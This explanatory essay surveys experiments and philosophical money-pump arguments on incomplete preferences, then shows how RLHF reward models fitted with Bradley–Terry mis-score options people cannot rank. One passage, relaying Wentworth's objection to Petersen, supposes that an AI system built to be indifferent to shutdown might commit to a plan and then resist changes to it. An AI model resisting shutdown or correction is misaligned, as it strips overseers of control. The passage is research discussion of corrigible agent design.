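Another of their experiments works like a small improvement test. People chose between a sure sum of money and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could randomise between the two. On average, they wanted to randomise when the sure sum was anywhere from $5.30 to $12. Someone indifferent between the gamble and $9 should take $10 rather than randomise, and a dollar's difference is easy to notice. Indifference and inattention are therefore poor explanations, but hedging is still a good one.

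Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to distinguish people who mix options because they can't rank them from people who mix to hedge. Participants could bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition, take a lottery with a known chance of winning, or mix the two. Cettolin and Riedl varied the known chance to see over what range people mixed, then measured how much they would pay to do so. People who mix to hedge gain from it and should be willing to pay something, while people who mix because they can't rank the options need not be. About half the participants behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and unnoticed differences can't explain the pattern. Their test assumes that people who refuse to pay gain nothing from mixing, but a very small gain would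 produce much the same results.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) avoid that assumption. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each shape, they reported how high a known chance of winning would have to be before they preferred it to the bet. They could answer with a single percentage or a range. For any chance within the range, a coin toss would decide whether they got that chance or the bet. They also chose between the two bets, and could mix them in any proportion.

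Suppose a student answers "45% to 55%" for both shapes.

1. When the known chance is 55%, she chooses a coin toss between it and the left bet, though she could have had the 55% chance outright. If her preferences are complete, she must rank this coin toss at least as high as the 55% chance.
2. The same goes for a coin toss between the right bet and a 55% chance.
3. If she likes hedging, or at least doesn't mind it, another coin toss to decide between these two coin tosses is also at least as good as the 55% chance.
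4. But one shape is larger, so an even mixture of the two bets wins exactly half the time. The whole package is half a 50% chance and half a 55% chance, or 52.5%. She can't rank that at least as high as a 55% chance of the same prize.

So if her preferences are complete, a taste for hedging can't explain her answers. If they are incomplete, the first step fails, because choosing the coin toss shows only that she doesn't prefer the 55% chance.

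Students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues find that indifference can explain 32% of these cases and complete preferences with a taste for hedging another 38%. They attribute the remaining 30% to incompleteness, and call this a lower bound because people whose answers fit a complete preference may not have one. But it is a lower bound only if nobody makes mistakes. About 4 of those 30 percentage points come from cases where students gave two single percentages that didn't fit their choice of bet, which looks more like error than indecision. Confusion doesn't explain most of the result, though. Among all students, 73% at least once gave answers that no complete preference of this kind allows, as did 63% of those who did well on a quiz about the rules.

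The most informative comparison in the experiment is between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost identical areas. Students needed to judge only one length to compare the squares, but had to combine two lengths to compare the rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Answered exactly 50% for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |
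| Fit no complete preference with a taste for hedging | 19% | 28% |

The two tasks were about equally hard to get right, yet students tended to treat the squares as tied and the rectangles as a comparison they couldn't settle. This resembles the difference between choosing between two similar jobs and choosing between one that pays more and one that leaves more free time. But as with Tversky and Russo's rectangles, the question of which area is larger has a right answer, so the students lacked a precise belief rather than a preference.

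### Separate answers for ties and gaps

The economist Georgios Gerasimou, who has run several of these experiments, separates indifference from indecision by giving people a different way to express each. They can show indifference by selecting several options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), Gerasimou showed 138 participants 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. At the end he drew one menu. Participants who had selected every pair on it received one at random. Those who had selected only some pairs chose again, and lost money if they now wanted a pair they had left out. This made it risky to include an inferior option but not an equally good one.

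For 72% of participants, a single ranking with ties allowed came close to explaining their selections, and 83% of these rankings contained at least one tie. True ties are evidently common, at least among gift cards of equal value, and a researcher who treated every double selection as a sign of incomplete preferences would greatly overestimate how common incompleteness is. But participants who couldn't rank two items had no way to decline and might have selected both, so selecting several options doesn't distinguish them from participants who were indifferent.

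People can express indecision only if they are able to put off choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. For most of those who deferred, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their choices better than utility maximisation did.

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 participants in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries in each of five rounds. Participants could answer "I'm not choosing now" each time. If they did and the experimenters later drew that menu for payment, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents. They received no feedback or new information between rounds.

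| Share of participants who | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| made choices that all fit one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |

Practice removed much of the inconsistency but hardly any of the deferral, which occurred mainly on the harder menus. That is some reason to think that people who defer aren't just confused or new to the task. Still, each deferral cost them less than a penny on average, so they may have deferred to avoid thinking. Halevy and colleagues add that people may also defer to keep their options open or because they expect to learn what they want.

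Dohmen and Gerasimou also combined the five rounds, treating two lotteries as tied if a participant had chosen each of them at least once from the same pair. By this measure, 26% of participants behaved as if they had one complete and transitive ranking, while about half violated transitivity. Nobody had a strict cycle, always choosing p over q, q over r and r over p, so the violations all involved apparent ties or deferrals. We would expect this if some of the apparent ties were really gaps in participants' preferences. But occasional mistakes would produce the same pattern, because choosing against a firm preference once is enough to create an apparent tie.

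### Letting people say "I don't know"

The most direct method is to ask people. They may answer "I don't know" out of laziness, so Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave 639 online participants a reason to be accurate. Each gamble's payment depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either one higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm then estimated their preferences and picked a gamble for them in a comparison they had never seen. It ignored every "don't know", so participants who didn't know had a reason to say so rather than risk misleading it with a guess.

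Of the participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave any averaged 3.3 out of 50, and the most anyone gave was 17.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between "the same" and "don't know". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to call gambles the same when the payments were similar, and to answer "don't know" when the payments were far apart. Nielsen and Rigotti also hid some payments from a separate group of 200 people. In this group, 3% answered "don't know" when both gambles contained the same hidden amount and were otherwise identical, compared with 36% when the hidden amounts were different.

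Halevy and colleagues object that a truthful answer may not be the most profitable one, and that a person who would rather have a coin toss than either gamble can't train the algorithm to toss one. The objection is fair, but it doesn't easily explain why people answered so differently for identical gambles than for distant ones.

A participant might be undecided because she doesn't know how likely a verb is, or because she doesn't know how much risk she wants to take. A set of probabilities can represent the first kind of indecision, and a set of utilities like the job seeker's can represent the second. Nielsen and Rigotti asked people whether they were sure of their estimate of the probability. Among those who were unsure, 43% had reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Among new participants who were told the exact probability, 37% reported a gap. Most of the gaps therefore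 seem to come from tastes, and more information about the world would not close them.

The same participants also made every comparison without the two extra answers, and they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those answers were available. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret such reversals as gaps in preferences that people didn't know they had, and on this reading 95% of participants had at least one gap. The 95% figure means little, because each person stated roughly 45 strict preferences, and someone who slips at random on 7% of them has a 96% chance of at least one reversal. The reversals were concentrated on the questions where other people most often answered "don't know", which is more informative, although people also slip more often on hard questions.

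### Inconsistent choices are not enough

Researchers could instead look for contradictions in ordinary choice data, without these special designs. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, reporting the results in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026). In each of 50 rounds, 154 participants divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed between rounds. Only one asset would pay out. Participants knew that the first had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but for the other two they knew only the combined chance of two in three.

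Choices fit some continuous, increasing utility function exactly when they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom from conflicts between two purchases to longer chains. Only 20 of the 154 participants satisfied it perfectly, but most came close. Dembo and colleagues score each person by how much the budgets must shrink before all contradictions disappear. At least 68% of participants scored above 0.9, which means that a cut of less than 10% was enough. Choices were also about as consistent as in a matching experiment where participants knew all three probabilities.

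Like the freelancer, an undecided investor will probably contradict herself at some point in 50 rounds. But so will someone with a complete ranking who occasionally misplaces the cursor, or someone whose complete preferences form a cycle. The test can also miss incompleteness, because a participant who has no idea how to trade off the three assets gets a perfect score if she always buys equal amounts of each.

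Dembo and colleagues point out that using three assets can separate incomplete preferences from nontransitive ones. With two assets, any contradiction includes a direct conflict between two purchases, but with three, a person's choices can form a longer cycle without such a conflict. We would expect this from someone who always has a strict favourite but whose preferences are cyclic. A direct conflict can't come from such a person, but it could come from indifference or a mistake as easily as from an unranked pair, so it doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete.

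### How common, and how far beyond small gambles?

Nielsen and Rigotti count 39% of people as having at least one gap in their preferences, Cettolin and Riedl about half, and Halevy and colleagues up to 73%. Even the lowest figure is hard to dismiss, because those people said themselves that they didn't know. Many people therefore probably have incomplete preferences. How often someone runs into a gap is much less clear, because it depends on the questions asked. The gambles for which only 3% of answers were "don't know" included some where one option paid more whatever happened. Halevy and colleagues mostly chose shapes of similar size, and in about one round in six they found answers involving ranges that complete preferences couldn't explain.

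Money lotteries are also an unusually easy case. Everyone wants more money, all the outcomes are on one scale, and the only thing to weigh is risk. Two careers or two cities differ in many more ways, and since people reported more gaps in their preferences between distant gambles, we might expect more gaps between careers or cities too. Nielsen and Rigotti conjecture that incompleteness increases with complexity. In their experiment with hidden payments, 76% of people answered "don't know" at least once, but some of those gambles had payments written as convoluted formulas, so the result is better evidence of difficulty with arithmetic than of incomplete preferences about careers. People also spend months thinking about a career, which may resolve gaps that would remain in a ten-second choice.

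The kind of conflict may matter more than the number of differences. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes an experiment by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher in which people chose between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and someone else. About a third preferred to let a coin decide. When the choice was between money for themselves and a mug for themselves, 6% did.

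The overview also covers a decision with far more at stake, in which German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time and only one ranking, picked at random, would count. Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found that 14% of applicants submitted contradictory rankings, though they had no strategic reason to. These applicants may have been indifferent, hedging or unable to compare the universities.

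## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss?

Many people seem to have incomplete preferences, but such preferences may still be irrational. The usual argument that they are irrational uses a money pump: a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

Philosophers first used money pumps against cyclic preferences. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells the original example, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. He starts with the assistant post and pays his department head $25 to switch to the associate post. He then pays another $25 to switch to the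 full professorship, and another $25 to switch back to the assistant post. He has lost $75 and is back in the post he started with, so the same trades can be repeated.

This works only if Mr S. doesn't look ahead. If he knows about all three offers, he can predict that he would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave him back in the assistant post and $75 poorer. He will therefore stop after the first trade, with a post he prefers to his old one.

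Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that catches him anyway. Suppose Mr S. has the full professorship and knows that he will get up to three offers, which end as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay $25 to keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate post.
3. Swap it for the assistant post.

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship minus $25 and the associate post. He pays as long as having the full professorship instead of the associate post is worth more than $25 to him. Yet he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

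### Permitted to lose

The job seeker's preferences contain no cycle. She prefers A+ (income 6.1, free time 2.1) to A (6, 2), and ranks neither against B (2, 6). Suppose she has A+, and a dealer offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A. She may accept both swaps, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A. She would then have A, although she prefers A+ and could have kept it.

But she may also refuse either swap, and one refusal prevents the loss. Mr S.'s preferences force him to lose, but whether she loses depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls pumps like hers "non-forcing" and considers them poor schemes for a dealer, who may end up having only traded B for A+.

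A person who regularly picks at random between incomparable options can fall into a money pump, but can avoid it by deliberately selecting one instead (Danan 2010, *Randomization vs. Selection*). The table shows how likely the job seeker is to end up with each offer.

| How she decides on each swap | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Draws a new random weight each time | 51% | 24% | 24% |
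| Draws one random weight and keeps it | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Always selects the higher income | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the coin, she accepts the first swap half the time and then the second half the time, so she ends up with A one time in four. In the third row, she never makes both swaps if she keeps the same weight, because a weight that favours B over A+ also favours B over A. Randomness alone therefore isn't the problem. Selecting deliberately isn't enough either, because if she selected B over A+ and then A over B, she would still end up with A. Her selections have to fit a single ranking that respects her preferences.

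A patient dealer could take much more from the coin tosser. Suppose he offers B+ (2.1, 6.1) for A+, then A for B+, then B for A, then a slightly worse version of A for B, and so on. He repeats any offer she refuses. After 40 offers, she will have accepted about 20 and lost about one point each of income and free time. No single swap goes against her preferences, but a large loss is almost certain.

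Tossing a coin between equal options is harmless, as Danan also points out. If A+ and B were equal for her, she would prefer B to A and refuse the second swap. She would toss a coin only between A+ and B, and she would be equally happy with either. So someone who tosses a coin every time because she treats incomparable options as ties takes a risk that she wouldn't take with real ties.

### Keeping what she has

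She could also refuse every swap between options she doesn't rank. She would then keep A or A+ when offered B, and keep B when offered either A or A+. An observer who inferred her preferences from these choices would find them intransitive, because she sometimes keeps A over B and sometimes keeps B over A+, but never takes A over A+.

Mandler (2005) argues in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete, and this example supports his claim. She trades only for options she strictly prefers, and her strict preferences are transitive, so she can't end up with something worse than she started with. The coin tosser's choices are intransitive in the same way, but she loses a quarter of the time. Intransitive choices alone therefore don't show that someone is irrational.

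If she keeps what she has, she can still miss a sure improvement. Suppose she has A, and the dealer offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A+. If she refuses B because she doesn't prefer it to A, she never gets A+. She hasn't lost anything she had, but a good way of choosing should avoid missed improvements like this as well as sure losses.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson thinks the job seeker should refuse the first swap in the original pump. If she accepts it, she can end up only with B or A. She prefers neither to A+, and A is worse than A+. He argues that it is irrational to accept a swap that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. If she follows this rule of precaution, she keeps A+ and the pump fails.

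He then uses the same precaution against her. His pump needs one more offer, which we can call A− (5.9, 1.9). She has A+, knows all the offers in advance, and can accept only one:

1. Swap A+ for A.
2. Swap A+ for A−.
3. Swap A+ for B+.
4. Swap A+ for B.

We reason backwards, as with Mr S. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A+ and B, so she might choose either. At the third, she can have B+ for certain, or go on and end up with either A+ or B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B+, and B is worse than B+, so precaution requires her to take B+. The second offer is then a choice between A− and B+, and she might choose either. At the first, she can have A for certain, or go on and end up with either A− or B+. She doesn't prefer B+ to A, and A− is worse than A, so precaution requires her to take A. She gives up A+ for A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

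If precaution is a requirement of rationality, incomplete preferences can force a loss just as cyclic ones can. Gustafsson derives the requirement from the two-swap pump:

1. It is irrational to make both swaps, because she would knowingly give up A+ for A.
2. If a series of choices is irrational but the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational. By then A+ is gone, and she has no preference between B and A.
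4. So the first choice is irrational. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will in fact do later, it is irrational even if she would have stopped at B.

The conclusion is odd if she is certain that she would stop at B. Accepting the first swap then amounts to choosing B over A+, which she could rationally do if that were the only swap on offer. Gustafsson agrees that this is puzzling but replies that none of the steps depends on an assumption about what she expects to do. That is correct, but someone who finds the conclusion implausible can take its implausibility as a reason to doubt one of the steps.

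Several premises carry the argument, and they are not equally secure.

| Premise | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. | Few people would deny this. |
| Preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in any possible situation, however unlikely. | Perhaps only situations she might really face should count. |
| Options that are no longer available don't affect which choices are rational now ("decision-tree separability"). | An earlier refusal might settle a choice between unranked options. |
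| An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice. | The fault might lie in failing to follow a plan. |

Gustafsson defends the last premise by arguing that a requirement on a whole series of choices couldn't guide anyone, since we never make the whole series at once. But an agent can adopt a plan at the start and follow it later, and most people have some experience of being guided this way.

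He also answers the complaint that nobody could rank every possible pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, and points out that a calculator doesn't have to store every sum it can work out. This explains how we can have preferences between lotteries we have never thought about, but it doesn't help with the job seeker, who has compared A and B and still ranks neither above the other.

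### Never take something worse than you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-swap pump, the job seeker may give up A+ for B, but she will not then take A, because A is worse than A+.

The policy also stops the forcing pump. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down B+, so she won't take B and will keep A+. If she reaches the second, she has already turned down A, so she won't take A−. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A+ or B+. Neither is worse than A, so precaution no longer requires her to accept A, and she can plan to refuse every offer.

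If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, following the policy never requires her to act against a strict preference. Suppose it did. She has turned down k and now has to choose between x and y. She prefers x to y, but the policy rules out x because k ≻ x. By transitivity k ≻ y, so both options are worse than k. But she could have foreseen this, so she would not have turned down k.

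The main objection is that her choices now depend on the past. She may swap A+ for B if that is the only trade a dealer offers, but not if she has already turned down B+, even though in both cases A+ and B are the same jobs and B+ is unavailable. Gustafsson regards turned-down options as sunk costs, which a rational person ignores.

People usually criticise attention to sunk costs because it leads to choices that go against present preferences, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. The job seeker has no present preference between A+ and B, so she can let the past decide without going against her preferences. Mr S., however, can avoid his money pump by following a plan only if he at some point refuses a trade that he prefers to make. Following a plan is therefore much easier to defend when preferences are incomplete than when they are cyclic.

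She could even accept decision-tree separability and agree that neither A+ nor B would be an irrational choice at the fourth offer, using the policy only to pick between them. She would then have to reject the premise that an irrational series of choices always contains an irrational choice. If a person with no preference may pick by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to pick by remembering what she turned down.

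Another objection is that the policy gradually makes her act as if her preferences were complete. Once she has given up A+ for B, she will always keep B when someone offers A, and an observer will conclude that she prefers B to A. The observer is right if a preference is just a disposition to choose, but if it is an attitude, she may still see no reason to rank B above A and may keep B only because she gave up A+ to get it.

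Even judged by behaviour alone, her preferences can remain far from complete under this policy. The policy settles a choice between two unranked options only if she has turned down something better than one of them. Turning down A+ settles the choice between A and B, but not the choice between A+ and B+. To settle that one, she would have to turn down an even better version of one of those jobs, which will never happen if A+ and B+ are the best of their kinds.

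### A contract between two friends

Avoiding losses isn't enough to make incomplete preferences acceptable if an agent with them would do better by completing them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent would do better. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when offered mushroom, and mushroom when offered anchovy, much like the job seeker who keeps whatever she has. He changed his mind because such an agent misses improvements.

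Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both want to. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. The pair behaves like a single agent with two values, and pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B.

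Suppose that on half of their evenings together they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. They have four possible plans.

| Plan | What they eat | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
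| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If each gives up his veto, both do better. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. When one kind of offer is more common than the other, the friends can randomise. For example, if two-thirds of evenings start with anchovy, John always gives way and David gives way with probability ½. This again leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni.

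Wentworth and Lorell show that such an improvement is possible whenever an agent's preferences violate negative transitivity, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that such agents have an incentive to sign contracts, or modify themselves, until no such triple remains. A single utility function then fits their preferences, as long as any remaining gaps count as ties.

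They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The friends plan ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade. They also have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. The first weakness matters most here. Accepting both swaps is better than refusing both, but the friends would see this without a contract if they compared whole plans instead of single swaps. They lose out because they veto each swap separately, so the example shows a loss from shortsighted trading rather than from incomplete preferences.

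### Choosing among plans

A formal reply, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), describes an agent that compares whole plans. The agent may choose any available plan as long as it prefers no other available plan. It can reconsider later, but among the plans that are still acceptable, it picks one that was not worse than any other plan available earlier. This extends Thornley's policy from single options to plans.

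Petersen proves that such an agent never takes a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, whether it knows what will happen or only how likely each event is. With the pizza offers, it would reject the plan of refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better for each friend. The other three plans remain, and it ranks none of them above another. It gets the improvement that Wentworth and Lorell describe without first deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings.

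Wentworth objected that this only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. An agent that picked "accept only anchovy" will act like one that prefers anchovy. This matters for designing AI systems that have no preference about whether people shut them down, because such a system might pick a plan at the start and then resist changes to it.

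Petersen answers that an agent's preferences determine which plans it may choose, not which one it chooses. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off toward either. When we see it walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

Petersen and Wentworth are answering different questions. Petersen's point is enough to answer whether incomplete preferences are irrational, since the agent avoids the loss even though it had no ranking when it chose. We could apply the small improvement test to many copies of the agent, and after a slight improvement to one of the three plans, some copies may still choose another. But Wentworth is right that an agent's initial lack of preference may make little difference to what that particular agent does once it has started.

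Offers that the agent never imagined are harder to deal with. Suppose the job seeker gives up A+ for B, thinking that the matter is closed, and a dealer then unexpectedly offers A. To avoid a loss she has to keep B, even though she could not have planned for this choice. Petersen shows that such surprises can settle only some choices. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then, however many surprises the agent meets, its choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. A+, A, B+ and B form two groups, and the choice between A+ and B+ stays open.

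### Why transitivity becomes harder to defend

Completeness also supports the money-pump argument for transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference, like Mr S.'s, and that transitivity can fail in other ways. Luce's coffee drinker, for example, is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first, with one cube of sugar, to the last, with five.

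If her indifference means that neighbouring cups are exactly equal for her, a small payment will make her move from one to the next. A dealer could pay her a cent for each of the 400 moves from the first cup to the last, $4 in all. If she would then pay $5 to have the first cup back, she ends up with the cup she started with and $1 less. Someone who looks ahead would foresee the loss, but the example shows how small payments turn ties into strict preferences and so create a cycle.

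If she finds neighbouring cups incomparable, a difference of one cent need not make her prefer either cup. She may refuse each trade, so the dealer can't force her to trade her way along the row.

More generally, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but not x ≽ z, so that transitivity fails. If preferences are complete, then z ≻ x, which closes a cycle that the dealer can try to exploit. If they can be incomplete, x and z may be incomparable, in which case there is no cycle. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, concludes that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete.

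He argues that it still works if preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, as on Broome's account of "better". If it is only vague which complete ranking a person has, then any way of making her preferences exact on which x ≽ z fails gives z ≻ x, so the cycle returns. Whether the lawyer and the clarinettist illustrate a gap or a vague ranking therefore also affects the case for transitivity.

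In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposes Suzumura consistency as a weaker requirement than transitivity for people whose preferences may be incomplete. It forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. If x₁ ≽ x₂, x₂ ≽ x₃, and so on up to xₙ, then xₙ must not be strictly preferred to x₁. Transitivity would also require x₁ ≽ xₙ, whereas Suzumura consistency allows x₁ and xₙ to be incomparable.

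His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as showing no difference. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks rationality does not require this.

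The example depends on calling Bob and Carol equal. The job seeker would say that two students who each win on one subject are incomparable, and if the teacher agreed, her ranking would be transitive. The guarantees of Suzumura consistency are a better reason to adopt it than this example. It rules out the cycles that force a loss on people who trade without looking ahead. A person's preferences satisfy it exactly when she could fill their gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking. If her preferences are already complete, it implies transitivity. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z, completeness would give z ≻ x, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

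The teacher's preferences could still let her suffer a loss. When awarding a prize, she could swap Ann for Carol, whom she leaves unranked against Ann, and then Carol for Bob, whom she ranks equal to Carol. She would end up with Bob, who is worse than Ann. Bradley adds a rule for choosing that prevents this when all three are available. It first eliminates any option that is worse than another, then any option equal to one already eliminated. Bob is eliminated because he is worse than Ann, and Carol because she equals Bob, which leaves Ann. If preferences are transitive, as the job seeker's are, the rule keeps exactly the maximal options. Petersen's rule for plans builds on Bradley's. His proof that the agent never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain doesn't require transitive preferences, but his result about groups of comparable options does.

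To show that incomplete preferences are irrational, a defender of completeness has to explain what is wrong with letting a past refusal settle a choice between unranked options. Pointing to the loss is not enough, because an agent who remembers the refusal avoids it. The defender could reply that anyone who follows such a plan already has complete preferences in every sense that matters. But the job seeker may have no preference between two plans when she starts, and still have none after someone slightly improves one of them, so no single utility function describes her when she chooses.

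## What does a reward model learn from people who are forced to choose?

Developers of AI systems usually represent people's preferences with a single utility function anyway. They train a reward model, a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. Comparing two answers is often much easier than grading one on a scale. But in most comparisons, people have to pick a winner even when they can't rank the two answers.

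### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and typically took three to five seconds to answer. A reward model learned to predict their answers while the agent learned to behave in ways the model scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

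Developers of language models have adopted the method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how they first train a language model on good example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the score of output x, then

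P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is Luce's formula u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)), with the score r as the logarithm of u. For each comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, so training adjusts the scores to make people's answers as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends reading the formula as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process".

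The formula assumes that every output has a place on one scale, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. Together, these assumptions make odds multiply, so if x beats y 3 to 1 and y beats z 2 to 1, x must beat z 6 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that data fit the formula if and only if we can give each option a positive number so that the odds between any two compared options equal the ratio of their numbers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, makes the same assumptions because it uses the same formula.

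### Where the best fit puts B

The freelancer who draws a random weight takes A over B half the time and A+ over B 51.25% of the time. She always means to take A+ over A, but suppose she occasionally clicks the wrong button and is recorded as choosing A+ only 95% of the time. The odds are then 19 to 1 for A+ over A and even for A over B, so the formula requires odds of 19 to 1 for A+ over B. The actual odds are about 1.05 to 1, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

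If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is:

| | Her choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 51.25% | 67% |

With A's score set at 0, B gets about 0.65 and A+ about 1.35. The fitted model therefore predicts that she will choose B over A two times in three, though she has no preference between them. It also understates her only preference, which is for A+ over A.

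This happens because the best fit has to reproduce each option's total number of wins. When every pair is compared equally often, it therefore ranks the options by how often they win. A+ wins 73% of its comparisons, B wins 49% and A wins 27.5%. A's win rate is low only because half of its comparisons are against an improved copy of itself, while B is never compared with an improved copy of B.

If we replace A+ with the slightly worse offer A−, the fitted ranking reverses. She chooses A over A− 95% of the time and B over A− 51.25% of the time, and the fit predicts that she will choose A over B two times in three. Her attitude to A and B and the record of her choices between them are the same in both datasets, so the fitted ranking depends entirely on whether A+ or A− was added.

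Changing the mix of comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because B ends up strictly between A and A+ as long as the data include some of each pair. If comparisons of A+ with A are ten times rarer than the others, B's lead over A shrinks to 54–46, but the model predicts that she will take A+ over A only 58% of the time. More data doesn't help either, because no Bradley–Terry model matches her true choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that training on unlimited data finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to those probabilities on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

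### What developers do with undecided answers

Christiano and colleagues let their contractors prefer either of two clips, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, so no one was forced to choose. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a win for each clip in the reward model's training data and left out the "can't compare" responses.

Both treatments lose information about the job offers. If the freelancer answers "can't compare" whenever B is involved, and the developer drops those answers, nothing in the data connects B's score to the scores of A and A+, so any score for B fits equally well. The reward model will still give it one. If the developer instead counts each of those answers as half a win, the fit is almost the same as before, with B exactly halfway between A and A+.

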